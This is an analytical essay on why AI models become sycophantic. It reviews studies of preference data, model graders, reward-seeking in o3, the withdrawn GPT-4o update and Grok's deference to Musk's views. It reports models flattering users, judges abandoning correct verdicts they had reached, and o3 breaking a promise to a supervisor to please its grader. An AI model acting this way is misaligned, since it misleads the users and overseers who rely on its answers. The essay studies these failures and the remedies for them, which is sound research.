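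Raters might prefer a reply that agrees with the user because it seems kind, even if they think the user is wrong, or because they share the user's belief. On contested questions, the second reason makes the model's behaviour depend on current opinion. Suppose a user asserts X, and each rater chooses the reply that matches their own belief 80% of the time. If 60% of raters believe X, raters overall choose the agreeing reply 56% of the time. If 45% believe it, that falls to 47%. With β at 5, training would teach a model that initially agrees half the time to agree 77% of the time in the first case and 35% in the second.

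If raters' own beliefs matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. Itai Shapira and colleagues conjecture that using independent raters would therefore produce less sycophantic models, but they did not test this.

They also derive a correction, which subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false claim:

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ ÷ m₀), or zero if that is negative

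In the example with a gap of 0.2, λ is also 0.2, and the share of agreeing replies stays at the initial 30%. Of all the models that agree no more often than the starting model, the corrected model differs least from the one ordinary training would have produced. But the correction doesn't make the model less sycophantic than it was at the start, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement.

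The larger problem for contested questions is that the penalty applies only to claims known to be false. In 2013, nobody could have said whether a parent who doubted the antibiotics was wrong. If developers instead penalised the model for agreeing with any user, they would also discourage it from accepting good objections.

The paper's experiments tested the diagnosis but not the penalty. For each question with a known answer, the researchers collected 64 replies that endorsed a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Optimising the reward further, by choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger batch, made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

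### Whether preference data is to blame

A positive covariance shows that preference training will increase agreement, but not how much the model agreed beforehand. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured this earlier agreement in three small open models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. Before preference training, a model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example replies. The table gives the percentage sycophancy scores after each of these two stages.

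| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning right answers | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Siding with the user's opinions | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Validating the user in personal matters | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. The largest late increase was in OLMo 3, whose score for siding with users' opinions rose by another 11.7 points when it trained on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics.

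Yang and colleagues also found a direction in each model's internal activity associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly the training texts activated it. The fine-tuning and preference data scored about the same per example in two of the three model families, but models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. In all three families, the replies that raters chose scored higher than those they rejected, so the preference data did favour sycophancy, even if other stages contributed more.

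These results weaken the claim that human preferences are the main cause, but they don't rule preferences out. All three models are small. Much of their fine-tuning data also came from larger models that had been through preference training, so human preferences could have influenced them through that data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not trace this.

Raters' bias toward agreeable replies appears modest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a model to rate how agreeable the replies were in three collections of human comparisons. Raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, whose raters imagined they had written the requests, and by 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own questions. The gap was only 1.5 points in Community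 Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to capture diverse values. In all three, the most common result was a tie in agreeableness.

Agreement is often right, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also separated the claims by how well supported they were.

| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
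| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |

Raters in the first two collections preferred agreement on contested facts by about 8 to 10 points. They preferred valid claims by more, so they were not simply rewarding flattery. But a small preference can grow, as the earlier arithmetic shows.

A model grader's instructions can introduce the same bias. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a grader reward a small Llama model for qualities they expected to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 steps of training, the model's rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher than when the instructions played down those qualities. Randomly chosen qualities sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

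### Graders that pass on their mistakes

Many model graders compare answers with a reference solution, which may be out of date or reflect one side's view on a contested question. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, tested what happens when the reference is wrong. They had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark 1,151 answers that GPT-3.5 had written to school and university physics questions. Three people had marked the same answers.

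The researchers created false solutions by making changes such as flipping a sign or multiplying the answer by ten. They measured the average gap between the models' marks and the human marks as a share of the marks available. When they averaged the five models' marks, the gap was 0.127 without a solution and 0.316 with a false one. On five multi-step questions, all five models gave zero to an answer that people had given full marks.

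The models had been told to compare answers strictly with the solution provided, so they were partly just following instructions. But a developer might also tell a grader to mark against the standard reference during training. If that reference were wrong, a model that worked out the physics correctly would lose marks, and it would gain them by retracting its answer in favour of the false one. Yeadon and colleagues did not train any models, so they did not measure how much of the error a model would learn.

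The graders still ranked answers fairly well. Their rank correlation with human marks fell only from 0.849 without a reference solution to 0.772 with a false one. But training that compares several answers to the same question can go wrong, because the false solution misleads the grader about all of them.

Five human markers hardly agreed at all about which of 55 sets of physics essays were better. Showing the models examples with marks reduced the average error of their combined marks from 13.4 to 3.2 out of 100, but the rank correlation with the human average stayed close to zero. The models had learned the marks people usually give without learning how to rank the essays. On contested questions, a model grader could likewise come close to the average expert's marks without being able to tell which answers are better.

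Even a grader that can check the evidence may defer to somebody else's verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four models tools for running code and inspecting files, and had them judge whether an AI agent had completed a task. They added a note saying that a domain expert had already reached the opposite verdict. The note led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the tasks. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' reversals, the judge had investigated and stated the right conclusion before going along with the note.

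A judge told that most specialists now reject the antibiotics could treat a model's answer in the same way. Unlike the invented note, the specialists' view would be real evidence, but a judge that abandons its own findings so readily would probably give it too much weight.

### Whether models follow what they think a grader wants

A model can earn rewards by repeating whatever was rewarded before, but it could also learn the more general habit of working out what the grader wants and doing that. If graders' views changed, a model that had only learned to assert X would keep asserting it until it was trained further, while a model that had learned to follow its grader might switch as soon as it learned of the change.

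Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research tested for this second habit in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents indicated that the grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.

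They then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's behavior therefore depended much more on what it had learned about the grader.

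The researchers found a similar trend when the documents were about harmless coding style. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over those of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the researchers set two of those other authorities against each other, o3's behaviour changed comparatively little. This suggests that training had made o3 more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than to documents in general.

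These versions of o3 had received no safety training, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. Højmark and colleagues did not ask about disputed facts and limit their conclusions to the kinds of tasks they tested. Still, their method would suit contested questions. A researcher could teach one copy of a model that graders favor the antibiotics and another that graders don't, without changing what either copy knows about the trials. The researcher could then see whether their answers differ.

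### OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI gave a fuller account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company noted that such feedback can favour agreeable replies. It believed that the new reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

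The company's tests before release had the same weakness, so users' approval influenced the decision to release as well as the training. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway.

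This is good evidence that OpenAI changed its rewards and that the resulting model was more sycophantic, but weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that several changes, including to how the model used memory and recent information, had each looked beneficial alone but may have combined to cause the problem. The company did not publish a comparison in which it removed only the thumbs-up reward, so outsiders can't tell how much that reward contributed. The episode also concerned users' feelings and personal decisions more than questions that divide experts.

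### Grok's answers to disputed political questions

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how a developer can change a model's answers without retraining it. In July 2025 a user asked Grok what the greatest threat to Western civilisation was, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk objected and promised to fix the answer by morning (WBUR, 2025). Grok then named low fertility rates, a concern Musk has often raised. WBUR mentions no new evidence about either threat.

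The New York Times tested a series of such changes to Grok's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from a University of Chicago survey, using the different system prompts xAI had given it over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*. Fortune (2025) reported that a July change instructed Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased.

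According to the summary in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), xAI's updates to Grok's instructions had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions by July 11, mostly those about government and the economy. About a third of the answers, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left.

Because the reporters changed the system prompts, their test is good evidence that the prompts affected the answers. It doesn't show whether xAI also changed Grok's training. It also doesn't show whether the new answers were better, since many of the questions were about political values. A grader using the owner's opinion as the standard would have counted the changed answer about Western civilisation as a correction.

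Grok 4, released that same month, sometimes looked for Musk's opinion without being told to. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed that it consulted his views when asked whether people should colonise Mars. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views before it answers* reported that the system prompt instead told Grok to seek sources representing all sides of controversial topics.

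xAI's explanation, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison in a July 15 blog post, was that Grok had no opinion of its own. Knowing that xAI had made it, Grok searched for what the company or Musk had said so that it could align itself with them. As Willison (2025) also noted, xAI then added an instruction that responses "must stem from your independent analysis". This describes what Grok did but not why it had learned to treat its owner's views as a guide. Rewards in training could have taught it to, or it could have inferred this from text about companies and their owners. The public evidence doesn't settle the matter.

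### When deferring to a grader helps

There is a good case for training models to follow their graders. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 75% of the time, its grader is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the grader is right three times out of four. A model that always adopted the grader's view would raise its accuracy from 75% to 90%.

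The physics study supports this. When Yeadon and colleagues gave the model graders the correct solutions, the average error of their combined marks fell from 0.127 to 0.083. The number of answers that got full marks from all five models but zero from the human markers fell from 13 to 2. The solutions helped less when there were several acceptable ways to answer, and all five models gave zero to 12 good answers, up from 9.

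Deference can help even when the advice is poor. In the experiments by Brown and colleagues, the expert's note always contradicted the judge's original verdict, right or wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the note overturned 18% of the right verdicts but corrected 30% of the wrong ones. By Lee's rule for when a challenge helps, any judge with those rates would become more accurate if it was initially right less than 62.5% of the time. About a third of the corrections came from the judge investigating better, and the rest from it going along with a note that happened to be true.

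A shift in opinion may also be good evidence. If the number of graders who think the antibiotics work falls from 60 to 45 because a large trial found no benefit, training the model to follow them would bring its answers up to date. This would be useful because models often mention a change in medical advice without fully applying it.

The argument is weakest on contested questions because graders are less reliable there. If they split 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, a grader picked at random is right at most 60% of the time, since only one side can be right. The model that was right 75% of the time would lose accuracy by deferring to individual graders. A large panel's majority could do better if its members judged independently. Developers would also need to know how accurate the graders are, which they can check on settled questions but not on contested ones.

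### What developers could change

One remedy is to show the grader the original and revised answers in random order, with the relevant evidence, but without saying which came first or which the user preferred. This would prevent the grader from rewarding a concession for sounding humble, or a refusal to concede for sounding confident. The grader's own opinion could still affect the grade, since a grader who believes the antibiotics work would still favour the answer that recommends them.

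Hiding information can also remove useful evidence. Brown and colleagues told Sonnet 4.6 to reach its own conclusion because earlier reviews might be unreliable. With that instruction, the note overturned 5% of right verdicts, down from 18%, but it also corrected only 12% of wrong ones, down from 30%. Developers should therefore hide who holds each view but keep the reasons given for it.

Mixed panels would reduce some of the remaining bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative groups of raters, and the smallest preference for agreement they measured was in the dataset designed for diversity, but the three datasets differed in too many other ways to show that diversity was the reason. A panel with equal numbers on each side would not reward a model for favouring either, and its marks would not change when public opinion did. But it would also treat a claim that nearly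 every expert rejects as if experts were evenly split, so someone would still have to decide which questions should get a balanced panel.

Adding graders doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stressful working conditions could push many raters' judgments in the same direction, so that averaging would not cancel the bias. They have not tested this hypothesis, but averaging doesn't cancel a shared bias, whatever its cause. With false solutions, the combined marks of the five physics graders had an average error of 0.316, compared with 0.216 for Gemini 3 Pro alone. Peer prediction doesn't require a correct verdict either, but it can reward a shared mistake.

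Grading the reasons separately from the conclusion looks more promising for contested questions. Graders who disagree about the antibiotics could still agree on how much the Academy's guideline should lower a model's confidence. They could then reward the model for lowering its confidence by that amount, and the target would stay the same even if the number of graders who believe in the drugs fell from 60 to 45.

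This depends on graders agreeing about the evidence, which they often won't, and on their following it. Brown and colleagues tried a checklist that made the judge cite a specific observation for each requirement, but it reduced harmful reversals only from 18% to 16%. Since the judges often reached the right conclusion before deferring, developers could have them record their findings before seeing anyone else's verdict. A model might still learn to write reasons that graders like, so graders should check those reasons against the documents.

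The simplest remedy is to leave contested questions out of the reward. The model would then get no reward for matching current opinion on the antibiotics, but it could still learn from other questions that agreement is rewarded. In the example based on Itai Shapira and colleagues' formula, a reward gap of 0.2 raised agreement from 50% to 73%. If the reward model had learned that gap entirely from settled questions and applied it to contested ones, leaving out the contested ones would not have prevented the increase. Developers would also have to keep the list of contested questions current, and they could not reward good partial retractions on the questions that most need them.

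*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping imperfect grades but telling the model how imperfect they are. Each training example describes its grader, for instance how easily the user can sway it. After training, the developer asks the model to answer as if for a strict grader. In a test on one-digit addition where the rewards favoured agreement, the method reduced a small model's rate of endorsing wrong sums from 47.9% to 21.6%, but it failed in three of nine training runs.

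In their other test, the researchers trained a model on politically slanted articles labelled with their slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. An automated judge rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% when the training articles had no labels. But the model had scored 82.0% before training on any slanted articles, so the labels prevented only part of the decline.

For the antibiotics, a developer could label each grade with the panel and the year, so that the model might learn what a 2013 panel believed without treating that belief as the answer. Nobody has tested this on contested medical questions. The developer could accurately describe the panel's membership and date, but would need some idea of what a better panel would do differently before asking the model to answer for one.
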